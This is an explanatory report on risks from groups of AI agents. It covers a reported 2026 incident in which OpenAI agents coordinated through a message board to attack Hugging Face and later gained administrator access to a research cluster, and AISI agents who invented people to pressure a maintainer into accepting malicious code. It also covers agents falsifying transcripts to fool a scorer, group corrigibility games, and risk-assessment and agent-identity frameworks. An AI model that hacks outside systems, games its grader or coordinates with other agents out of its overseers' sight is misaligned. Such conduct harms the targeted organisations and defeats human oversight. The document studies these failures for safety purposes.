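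The course of events is evidence against the strongest version of this reading. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the board's active agents to over 90% after one agent found a way in and another reproduced it and posted the method. One agent hesitated because nobody had authorised it to touch Hugging Face, but carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An agent willing to cheat on a test may not be willing to attack a company, and at least some agents moved from one to the other with encouragement.

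Other agents refused. A few read the board, recognised the attack as unethical and left. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it did.

The sceptics are probably right about who joined, but the board clearly gave those agents more opportunities, because it made one agent's discovery available to hundreds. It's less clear how much the group also changed their judgement. Running the same agents on the same impossible tasks, with and without a board, would help answer this.

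The investigation had other limits. OpenAI set its scope and could redact non-public information, and the investigators had only six days on site. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and could not rule out that it misled them, since copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scorer.

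### Reused accounts and a divided job

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had open internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

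AISI observed that one agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. This is weak evidence that the group had a goal of its own, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and an agent can use an abandoned account without sharing its previous owner's plans. AISI can't say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. As at OpenAI, some of them believed they had no legitimate way to succeed, in this case because their instructions contained mistakes. Others misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

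The third incident is a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude. According to Anderson, Claude divided the work into tasks that looked harmless, and other Claude agents carried them out. The hackers supplied the goal, so the case can be explained without a collective goal among the agents. It does show that a group of agents can cause harm even if the agents carrying out the tasks don't know what the tasks are for.

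### Why safe members can form an unsafe group

Anderson concludes that safety is often "non-compositional", meaning that a group may lack a safety property that all its members have. An agent that refuses harmful tasks cannot prevent harm that comes from a combination of tasks it never sees. Such harm can also be accidental, as with the service agents whose credits are each permitted but together exceed a company's cap.

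Adding agents can make a group less safe, even if each agent is as safe as before. Suppose each of 50 agents refuses a harmful action 90% of the time, independently of the rest. If any agent can carry out the action alone, all 50 must refuse to prevent it, and the chance of that is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Giving every agent a veto has the opposite effect. Agents that each object only 10% of the time would together block the action about 99.5% of the time. Copies of one model tend to decide alike, which brings both results closer to those of a single agent.

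Both kinds of rule applied during the Hugging Face attack. A single agent could publish stolen credentials without asking anybody. But an agent that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access first asked the others for consent. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent dropped the idea.

A group can also drift toward worse conduct as its members improve one another's work. This may help explain why Shen and colleagues' teams behaved less ethically than single agents. In their study, which also appeared as *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), one agent made a proposal and agents with other specialisms improved on it. If each specialist makes the plan slightly better for the business but slightly less ethical, these changes add up, and the final plan may be one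 that no agent would have proposed alone. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, so the result doesn't depend only on an AI grader.

Anderson suggests that the Hugging Face swarm might be like Shen and colleagues' teams, with the group less aligned than its members. The comparison is loose, because those teams had assigned roles and a business to run, while OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone.

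### Agents that accept correction and groups that don't

Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) introduced a model in which uncertainty gives an agent a reason to be corrigible. Suppose an agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of gaining 10 points and a 40% chance of losing 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average. If the agent instead waits for a person who can tell whether the action is good, and who allows only good actions, waiting is worth 6. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

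6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*

The agent therefore does at least as well by waiting as long as the person is wrong no more than 40% of the time.

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) asked whether agents that would each wait for human approval when alone would still wait when other agents are present. In their example, two countries' AI systems, A and B, detect a threat to undersea cables. Each can act immediately, wait for approval or shut itself off. The table shows the payoffs when neither shuts off, with A's first.

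| | B acts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B has shut itself off, A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so A is corrigible on its own, and so is B. When both are running, A still prefers to wait if B waits. But if B acts, A gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. So there are two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both act. Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if waiting together is an equilibrium and no equilibrium gives any agent a reason to bypass human approval. This pair meets the first condition but fails the second.

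A and B may still wait for approval. If A believes that B will wait with probability *p* and otherwise act, waiting is worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) to A and acting is worth 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Waiting is better whenever *p* is above one third, so a credible promise from B to wait could be enough to keep A waiting.

The two countries are partly rivals, but Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem can also arise when everyone receives the same payoff. In their main model, an agent expects its action to be worth *m*, with a standard deviation of *s*, and *b* measures how unreliable the person's decisions are. A lone agent waits if

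|*m*| ≤ *s*²/(2*b*)

With *s* and *b* both equal to 1, it waits when *m* is between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is confident enough to act or shut itself off without asking.

If the values of the agents' actions simply add up, a group of corrigible agents of any size is also corrigible. This can fail when actions are worth more together. Suppose two agents repair opposite ends of a cable, and finishing both repairs is worth an extra 0.15. An agent that expects its own repair to be worth 0.4 would wait for approval if it were alone, because 0.4 is below its threshold for acting without approval. If it expects the other agent to go ahead, its repair adds 0.55, which is above the threshold, so it acts. When both agents are in this position, it is an equilibrium for both to act without approval.

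Agrawal and colleagues describe the additive case as "knife-edge" because slight departures from it can break the guarantee. But a small bonus only changes the behaviour of agents already near the threshold. An agent that valued its repair at 0.2 would still wait. The model also assumes that agents decide once, at the same time, with fixed beliefs and no chance to talk. It shows that proving one agent corrigible is not enough to prove a group corrigible, but it can't predict how often real groups would resist correction.

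*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a more hopeful result. It describes a design whose guarantee extends to any agents that the original agent creates. The chance of a violation stays within a limit that depends on errors in learning and planning. This could help when a lead agent creates its own helpers, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were separate runs that found one another.

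### Do rogue swarms become ambitious?

Anderson argues that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, through formation, drift and selection. He acknowledges that the evidence from the Hugging Face incident is mixed, and he expects the tendency to grow as agents become more capable.

The argument about how groups form is that agents with ambitious goals need more computing power, skill and access, so they get stuck more often and look for help. The agents at OpenAI did seek each other out after getting stuck, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. But these agents got stuck because their tasks were impossible, not because their goals were ambitious.

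More capable models could change which agents get stuck. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents have ambitious goals and always get stuck, while the other 990 get stuck 22% of the time. Ambitious agents then make up about 4% of those looking for help. If better models cut the ordinary agents' rate to 1%, the ambitious share rises to about 50%. This supports Anderson's prediction about which swarms will form. But the number of stuck agents also falls, from about 228 to 20, so there may be fewer swarms.

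Drift could happen within a swarm if agents occasionally pick up new goals. Agents with more ambitious goals have more reason to recruit others, so those goals might spread. Anderson calls this more speculative, and the Hugging Face swarm kept its modest goal of passing a test, though it pursued that goal by a growing range of means. Of the 100 agents whose motives Wijk and colleagues classified, 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the group. In contagion experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, support for AI supremacy spread on fewer models than harmless causes did, so these results don't suggest that ambitious goals spread better either.

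Selection could favour swarms that survive attempts to remove them. In early July, OpenAI wiped an earlier message board while repairing its host system, without understanding the board's importance, and agents soon built another. Anderson takes this as a sign that surviving swarms will be more persistent and covert, and therefore more ambitious. But being persistent and covert doesn't imply ambition, because an agent can pursue a small goal stubbornly. It's also unclear that any swarm survived, since the July agents were new runs. Their habit of leaving messages may have come from training, where OpenAI found that unauthorised communication had become more common. OpenAI believes the habit began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams.

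Selection might also act through later training. Accounts of the incident will probably end up in future models' training data, and some of OpenAI's models came into contact with the swarm during training. Anderson doesn't expect a large effect from one incident but worries about repeated ones.

The evidence so far supports Anderson on persistence more than on ambition. That is only mildly reassuring, because agents attacked another company just to pass a test. After Hugging Face locked them out, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising broken tasks and for stopping or asking for help. If this works, agents will have less reason to form such groups. OpenAI is also building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents.

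## How multi-agent risks are measured and ranked

Investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had kept records of what its agents did. A company that plans to use a group of agents would rather find such failures beforehand, and know how likely each one is and how much damage it could do. The methods for doing this are new, and they are much better at finding failures than at predicting how often they will happen.

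### The steps of a risk analysis

ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, divides risk assessment into three phases: identifying what could go wrong, analysing how likely and harmful it would be, and evaluating whether the organisation can accept it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) applies the first two phases to groups of agents that a single organisation controls. In one of its examples, one agent processes a company's new employees, a second gives them access to computer systems and a third sets up their pay.

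An analyst would start by recording which model each agent runs on, what it is allowed to do, which agents it exchanges messages with, and who can change or stop it. How the agents are connected affects what can go wrong. For example, a coordinator that assigns jobs can pass one mistake to every specialist, and the members of a swarm can persuade one another to accept a mistake.

The next step is to list the failure modes, the specific ways the group could fail. Reid and colleagues describe six. The table illustrates each with the agents that handle new employees.

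| Failure mode | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | The first agent misreads a job title, and the other two act on it. |
| Communication failure | A message between agents leaves out that the job is temporary. |
| Monoculture collapse | All three agents run on one model and misread the same unusual form. |
| Conformity bias | The access agent doubts a request but approves it because the others have. |
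| Deficient theory of mind | The first agent wrongly assumes that the pay agent knows the starting date. |
| Mixed-motive dynamics | The access agent, which its department rates on speed, skips a check that the others rely on. |

The analyst then tests for these failures in stages, to limit the damage the agents can do while they are still poorly understood. The company might begin with invented employees in a simulation, then give the agents copies of real requests that they can't act on, and then let them handle one small department. At each stage, it can compare the agents with a baseline, such as its human staff or a single agent, and ask a "red team" to try to make them fail.

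The last step is to combine likelihood and harm. Suppose the company hires 2,000 people a year and the first agent misreads the job for 2% of them, or 40 people. The access agent catches three quarters of these errors, so 10 people a year get access they shouldn't have. If each case costs $3,000 to fix, the expected cost is $30,000 a year. But if one case in 1,000 leads to a data breach costing $20 million, that adds 10 × 0.001 × $20 million, or $200,000 a year. Most of the $230,000 total then depends on the one-in-1,000 figure, which the company can hardly measure.

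The estimate also depends on how independent the agents are. If both run on the same model and the access agent catches only a tenth of the errors, 36 people get the wrong access, and the expected cost rises from $230,000 to $828,000.

Reid and colleagues did not estimate the size of any harm, because it depends on what the agents do in each organisation. They also focused on agents that fail through lack of ability, which they considered the main source of risk to organisations in 2025, and said much less about deception. Since the incidents of July 2026, organisations that run powerful agents have less reason to assume that lack of ability is the main risk.

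### Who governs the agents

An organisation can inspect and change all its own agents, but it loses this control when they deal with other people's agents. In their August 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues therefore divide deployments into three tiers by the minimum shared governance an analyst can assume.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example | Who can fix a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs them all | A company's agents for new employees | That organisation |
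| Federated governance | Several organisations follow agreed rules | Agents from several firms on a shared marketplace | Mostly the members acting together |
| Open environment | No central authority | Agents that meet strangers on the internet | Often nobody alone, because fixes need public infrastructure and collective action |

The tier also limits what an analyst can test. A company can rerun its own group of agents with one agent changed and see how the outcome differs. On a shared marketplace, it can change only its own agents and has to guess the instructions of the rest. On the open internet, it may not know which other agents its agents will meet.

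An analyst can easily pick the wrong tier by looking only at who runs the agents, and also has to ask what the agents could reach if they tried. OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which suggests singular governance, but they reached one another and another company's servers in ways OpenAI had not intended.

The framework applies only where an organisation governs at least one of the agents. It does not directly cover dealings between two consumers' agents, such as the private sale of a bicycle, or cases where people break rules they have agreed to.

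### Four ways to classify the risks

Hammond and colleagues classify multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by the mechanisms behind them. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks for AI versions of familiar failures in human groups. EAIR, a framework for company settings that Ma and colleagues released in October 2026, starts from the rules a company's work must not break.

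| Framework | What it classifies | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Three failure modes and seven risk factors, in any setting | Benefits, probabilities and risks that a single agent also poses |
| Reid and colleagues, 2025 | Six failure modes within one organisation | Outside agents, deception and the size of the harm |
| Huang and colleagues | Fifteen risks, each with a simulation | How often the failures occur in real use |
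| Ma and colleagues | Thirteen risks in company workflows, five of them tested | Markets and dealings between companies |

Hammond and colleagues' catalogue is the broadest, but it is hard to use for measurement because its risk factors overlap, which they acknowledge. The Hugging Face attack, for example, involved at least four: network effects, because one agent's discovery reached hundreds of others; selection pressures, because training had probably encouraged the agents to communicate; collective agency; and multi-agent security. A tally of incidents by risk factor would count this attack at least four times. The overlap matters less when only searching for hazards, since finding one twice is better than missing it.

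The catalogue also gives no probabilities. There were few real incidents to base them on in February 2025, so precise figures would have been guesses. But a company that can fix only two of its ten problems can't use the catalogue to choose which two.

A third weakness is that much of the evidence is old, coming from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 or from simple learning programs in small games. Some of the concerns have been confirmed in later tests, where newer models still formed cartels and escalated simulated wars. Other results have been more reassuring. For example, almost all groups of Mythos 5 agents with clashing instructions reached a truce. The age of the evidence is a good reason to repeat the old experiments, but it doesn't justify discarding the risk categories.

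### Fifteen risks from human groups

Huang and colleagues built a simulation for each risk and decided in advance what would count as a failure. In the three main groups of risks, agents may exploit incentives at others' expense, follow a majority or an authority against the evidence, or stick to roles and instructions that no longer fit. Three other risks, including hidden messages, fall outside these groups.

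One of the more useful findings is that agents did worst when their assignments were moderately vague, because their attempts to adapt clashed with the partial instructions they had. They did well when assignments were very clear, because they followed them, and when assignments were very vague, because they divided the work themselves.

The individual tests are less convincing. In the collusion test, three agents sold identical goods that cost them 10 each and set prices over ten rounds. A run counted as collusion if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or more. Collusion occurred in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also told agents to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they added a patient, reward-seeking personality. Huang and colleagues suggest that personality may affect collusion, but the samples are too small to show it.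 Even if the last two sets of instructions were equally likely to produce collusion, the three cases would all fall under the same set one time in six.

The test also doesn't cover the researchers' full definition of tacit collusion, which requires sellers to respond to undercutting in a way that makes it unprofitable. The test measures only prices, so agents that failed to see the advantage of undercutting would count as colluding. The sellers could also message one another, so any collusion may not have been tacit in the usual sense.

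A second test shows that results can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Three agents, A, B and C, each needed the same processor for a job with a six-hour part and a four-hour part. They could afford only the 20 cheapest hours. An agent that had just finished a part could move another agent to the front of the queue. A moved C to the front in four of six trials but never moved B, which was already next in line. When the move was free, A and C tended to take turns until the cheap hours ran out, and B never finished.

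Huang and colleagues call this monopolisation, and it was bad for B. But 20 hours are enough for only two ten-hour jobs, so at least one agent had to miss out. If A, B and C had taken turns, each would have finished its six-hour part, leaving two hours, too few for anyone's second part. The alliance completed two jobs, while equal turns would have completed none. The test therefore detects that agents shut another one out, but it does not show that the group as a whole did worse.

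### Testing company workflows

Ma and colleagues require stronger evidence to count something as a multi-agent failure. An analyst must identify where agents or their roles interacted, explain how that interaction contributed to the problem, show that the group broke a company rule, and cite the recorded steps that prove it. These conditions are meant to exclude failures unrelated to the interaction.

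They also record separately whether the group finished its task and whether a later step caught the failure. When several service agents together pay a customer more than the company allows, the customer still gets served, so a test that checked only for task success would miss the overpayment.

Ma and colleagues built simulated workflows for five of their 13 risks and tested them with ten models from seven companies. They did 1,158 runs in total, including some side experiments.

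| Workflow | Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Five service agents compensate one customer | Their payments together exceed the company's cap | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| A reviewer investigates an incident that a powerful vice-president blames on a supplier | The reviewer wrongly blames the supplier | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| Agents pass on the status of a discount request | The final email misstates it to the customer | 38 of 150 (25%) |
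| An agent asks a specialist agent for records on a user's behalf | The user gets restricted information | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| Agents choose who will review a contract | They bypass the reviewer with the necessary policy documents | 149 of 240 (62%) |

When an intern made the same accusation against the supplier, reviewers wrongly accepted it only 1.7% of the time. Reviewers also opened fewer pieces of evidence when the accusation came from the vice-president. In the records workflow, the specialist agent could have asked what the user was allowed to see, but it never did in the 90 runs.

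Four of the five failures occurred with all ten models, and no model was safest on all five. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra bypassed the right contract reviewer in only 17% of runs but disclosed restricted information in 67%. A company therefore can't assume that a model that did well in one workflow will do well in another.

The researchers designed each workflow to make a particular failure possible and visible, so the percentages don't predict how often real companies will have these problems. Comparisons between versions of one workflow are more informative. The service agents made larger payments and checked the customer's payment history less often when they were under stronger pressure to perform. In the contract workflow, removing time pressure did more than any other change tested to get contracts sent to the right reviewer and the decisive problem noticed.

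Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could find and repair the failures. An auditing agent read the records of 100 runs and found all 44 failures that the researchers had selected for it to find. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 runs, and some of those problems may have been genuine. Of its 81 findings, 80 cited steps that existed in the records. When simply asked to write a report, the same model cited existing steps in only 42 of 87 findings.

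Other agents then changed the workflows and reviewed the changes. Some repairs were ordinary controls, such as passing the user's permissions along with a request for records. In 100 new runs, the original failure came back only three times, always in the discount emails. However, all the new runs used the same model set-up. The earlier 44 failures in 100 runs are also not a fair baseline, because the researchers chose that mix on purpose. New audits produced 30 other findings, including 14 related risks, so fixing one failure did not make a workflow safe.

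### How experts rank multi-agent risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

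The experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, and 109 of them claimed expertise in multi-agent risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

Multi-agent risks were not among the five most severe.

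| Most severe risks | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

These figures assume that organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so a risk could miss the top five by a small margin. Multi-agent risks also missed the top five when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first in that vote with 26.8%, and the risk in fifth place received 21.6%.

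On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks, including the lowest-ranked, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures. These probabilities may be too high because the panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and such experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments estimated probabilities of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, though for much larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths.

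In written comments, the experts disagreed about what kind of risk this is. One described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". Another feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents that nobody could simply turn off. A third worried less about the sudden rise of a single powerful AI than about many agents that coordinate faster than people can intervene. The experts also disagreed about whether companies that provide computing and data should be responsible for multi-agent risks. Saeri and colleagues consider this a dispute about values that more data would not settle.

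If the first expert is right, the ranking may understate the importance of interactions between agents. A swarm that breaks into a company could count as a cyberattack, a dangerous capability or a multi-agent risk, and only the last would raise the multi-agent score. The experts also gave their final answers about eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, so their views may have changed.

### From simulation to deployment

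Expert opinion matters so much partly because there is little direct evidence from real deployments. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, which Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend judging by their validity. A valid simulation measures what it is supposed to, gives consistent results and matches what happens outside the laboratory.

Laboratory and field evidence agree best on pricing. The simulations of learning programs and the data from German petrol stations both pointed to higher prices, though they did not agree on the size or speed of the effect.

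In other cases, it is less certain that simulations match real conditions. Models in the vending-machine tests often recognised that their customers weren't real. Self-spreading messages that worked in small chains of agents mostly failed on a copy of Moltbook. Changing how often language models revised their prices was enough to turn collusion into competition. A simulation also includes only the links between agents that its designer thought of. If OpenAI had simulated its agents as isolated from one another, as it intended, it would not have discovered the message board.

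Simulations are good evidence that a failure can happen, and often of what makes it more likely, but weak evidence of how often it will happen. Reid and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of test, which helps if the tests don't all share the same unrealistic assumption.

Small samples are a separate problem and are expensive to fix. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. Anthropic's team of 45 agents used 27 million tokens in a single search for security flaws. Three hundred such searches would use 8.1 billion tokens and cost $81,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Repeating this for ten models under five conditions each would cost about $4 million.

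Adding agents to each run is no substitute for more runs, because agents that influence one another don't fail independently. Vaid's networks contained 3,072 agents in total but provided only 12 network-level results.

Outsiders can see even less when agents belong to different firms. Each firm can record its own agent's instructions and reasoning, but it has commercial reasons to hide them from other firms and from researchers. From the messages between agents, researchers might learn that two sellers charge the same price, but not whether they have the same costs. Public blockchains are a partial exception, because researchers can use them to count millions of payments between agents and trace where the money went. But blockchains don't record why an agent paid.

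Developers could fill part of this gap in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Testing a model with other agents can reveal problems that the developer can then correct, as Anthropic did when it trained Opus 4.8. But such tests lack standard methods. Huang and colleagues blame the shortage of systematic research largely on a lack of controlled test environments. In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation as a gap and note that other safeguards depend on such evaluation.

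Even a thorough system card could cover only a small part of the groups a model will work in. Ten popular models can form 55 different pairs and 2,002 different groups of five, counting those that include copies of the same model. Each group could also have different instructions, tools and links between its members. A developer can test its model with a few common partners, but the organisation that puts a group together will usually have to test that group itself.

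## Rules, identities and institutions for AI agents

A company can test its own agents before using them, but it can't test every outside agent they will meet. People deal with strangers by relying on reputation, courts and shared norms. If a builder takes a deposit and vanishes, customers can warn one another about the builder, and a court may be able to seize the builder's house. An agent usually owns nothing, and its operator can delete it, rename it or run a thousand copies of it. Reputation and redress therefore depend on reliably linking each agent to someone who can be held responsible for the harm it does.

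### Infrastructure outside the agent

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the problem with road safety. Training makes drivers safer, but roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras. They describe nine kinds of "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents affect one another and the world.

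| Infrastructure | Purpose | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Links an agent or its actions to a person or company | Reduces anonymity |
| Certification | Backs up claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use | Certifiers may be careless |
| Agent IDs | Identify one running copy of an agent and point to its certificates | Thieves can steal them |
| Agent channels | Separate agents' traffic from people's | Agents may use the human channel |
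| Oversight layers | Let a person or a monitoring program stop an action | People ignore frequent alerts |
| Communication protocols | Let agents exchange messages | Spam and malicious instructions spread too |
| Commitment devices | Enforce promises, for example through escrow | Software often can't check physical work |
| Incident reporting | Collects warnings from people and agents | False reports can swamp it |
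| Rollbacks | Reverse actions such as payments | Users may become careless |

A single company can benefit from oversight layers and rollbacks straight away. But agent IDs and communication protocols help only if others adopt them, and a bad standard is hard to replace once everyone uses it. Chan and colleagues cite the protocol that directs traffic between internet networks, which lets any network claim a route to any other. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube at home and accidentally took it down worldwide. Even so, networks have been slow to adopt a version that checks such claims.

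### How an agent ID would work

A workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies designed an ID scheme in August 2026, which Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe. Suppose the small publisher's agent is again looking for a translator. The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The translation firm proves its legal identity to an independent registry and registers its agent.
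2. The registry issues an identifier that works like a number plate. It reveals nothing by itself, but the registry can trace it to the firm.
3. The registry also stores a profile of the agent. This names the firm, the model the agent runs on and the tests it has taken, and sets out what the firm has authorised it to do.
4. The publisher's agent decides how much to check. For a $60 job, it might only confirm that the identifier exists. For a $60,000 job, it might ask for the firm's name and proof of authorisation.
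5. If the translation is gibberish and the translator's agent has disappeared, the publisher obtains the firm's name through a legal process and claims its money back.

The translator's agent also has to prove that it hasn't copied somebody else's identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests website certificates as a model. A certificate authority checks who owns a website and vouches for its public key, a number that anyone can use to check the owner's signatures. A registry could do the same for agents. The publisher's agent would then send a random number, and the translator's agent would sign it with a private key that an impostor wouldn't have.

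Hadfield and colleagues say the scheme needs no new law or government body, because companies could start with existing standards. But a registry that earns its fees from the firms it registers has little reason to turn any away. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without doing any checks. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one.

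Even a careful registry can certify only what someone can check. It can establish who is responsible for an agent, but it can't certify that the agent will never break a safety rule, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

### What engineers have built

Parts of such a system already exist. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, finds that standards bodies mostly treat agents as "workloads", like programs on a company's servers, instead of as users. Each agent gets a signed document that names it. Newer credentials also bind the agent to its owner and leave a trail back to a person. An agent's behaviour can't serve as its identity, because the same agent may respond differently to the same prompt.

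*Binding Agent ID* (2025) presents a prototype that checks the operator's biometric data and produces a cryptographic proof that the agent is running the registered program, so nobody can secretly substitute other code. The proof doesn't show that the program is safe, because a language model with unchanged code can still follow malicious instructions it reads on a web page.

In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other safeguards depend on. Such standards are hard to write partly because an agent may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, and an operator can clone it, split it into different versions or merge it with another. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want IDs to record an agent's ancestry. This record could also link helpers to the agent that created them, which would matter if that agent had divided a harmful job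 into harmless-looking parts.

### When a new name costs nothing

An ID supports a reputation only if losing the ID would harm its owner. Suppose a translator's agent makes a $10 profit on a $60 job if it does the work honestly and $60 if it delivers gibberish. Cheating once therefore earns it an extra $50. If the agent has one permanent name and a bad rating would end its business, it earns more by staying honest as long as it expects more than five further jobs. If it can get a new name for free, it can cheat on every job and make $60 each time.

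A deposit can remove this advantage. If the agent has to put down $55 and loses it for cheating, it makes only $5 by cheating, less than the $10 it would make honestly. But one deposit isn't enough for an agent that can copy itself. A thousand copies could share one good reputation, accept a thousand jobs and cheat on all of them before the first rating appears. They would make $60,000 and lose $55. The registry would therefore have to require a deposit for each open job, which would burden honest newcomers with little money.

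Registering an agent does not prevent its owner from registering more. Sun and colleagues point out that a registry can tie each identity to a cryptographic key without limiting how much influence someone gains by creating extra identities. David Reid reports in *The emergent societal implications of AI agent swarms* that the number of agents claimed on Moltbook rose from 37,000 to 1.5 million in a day.

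Sun and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to weight each account's influence by the money it has at stake. An owner with $1,000 then has the same total weight with one account as with a thousand accounts of $1 each, so creating fake accounts brings no extra influence. However, rich participants get more say. Another remedy is proof of personhood, which limits each human to one account for certain purposes. Tomašev and colleagues mention doing this by having verified people vouch for one another or by scanning irises. Neither method stops a person from renting out a verified account.

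### Reputation against privacy

Hadfield and colleagues propose "pairwise" identifiers. Existing login systems use these to show each website a different identifier for the same user, so two websites can't combine their records. If agents had them, two customers also couldn't discover that the same translation agent had cheated them both. Either the registry would have to collect ratings itself, or agents would have to carry references.

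Tomašev and colleagues favour verifiable credentials, which are signed references. A marketplace could certify that an agent had completed 200 jobs, and the agent could show this certificate to buyers elsewhere. But an agent has no reason to show a bad reference, so buyers would still need a way to learn about complaints.

An ID that reveals more is also more useful to attackers. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use leaked records to learn which agents handle valuable business and which websites they visit often, then plant malicious instructions on those sites. Less anonymity can also discourage whistleblowers. People who don't use agents may lose some privacy too, if websites ask them to prove they are human.

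Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive records and release them only after a legal process. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could also help during a negotiation. The publisher's agent could prove that it can pay $60 without revealing that its limit is $80, a figure the seller would otherwise use to raise its price.

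### An auction with equal budgets

Identification makes agents answerable but does nothing about unequal wealth. Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions for shared resources in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose envy test treats a division as fair when nobody prefers another person's share, including any unspent currency, to their own.

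Suppose Priya and Luis each get 100 credits. Their agents bid for 10 hours on a fast computer and 10 passes to a database, which the two users value differently. Each user gets a share of each resource in proportion to the credits their agent bids on it.

| | One computer hour | One database pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Priya** | 4 points | 1 point |
| **Luis** | 2 points | 3 points |

If each agent bids everything on its user's favourite resource, Priya gets all the computer hours, worth 40 points to her, and Luis gets all the passes, worth 30 to him. An equal split of both resources would give each of them only 25. The result also passes the envy test, because Priya would get only 10 points from Luis's share and Luis would get only 20 from hers.

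Tomašev and colleagues concede that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly. Suppose Luis's agent realises that nobody else is bidding for the database. It bids 10 credits there, still gets all 10 passes, and spends the other 90 credits on computer time. Luis now gets the passes and about 4.7 hours, for a total of 39.5 points. Priya gets 5.3 hours, worth 21 points to her, which is less than the 25 she would get from an equal split. Luis's share would give her 29 points, so the result fails the envy test even though the budgets were equal. If Priya's agent responds by copying Luis's bids, each user gets half of everything and 25 points, so the auction does no better than an equal split.

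The auction also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them, and it works only if each agent understands what its user wants. Budgets might not stay equal either, since rich users will soon have more credits if they can buy them with ordinary money.

### Markets with a mission

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", in which agents earn a currency by contributing to a public goal. They suggest starting with small trials, such as managing a university campus's energy supply. The approach is appealing because the goal is explicit and the agents can divide the work among themselves without a central planner.

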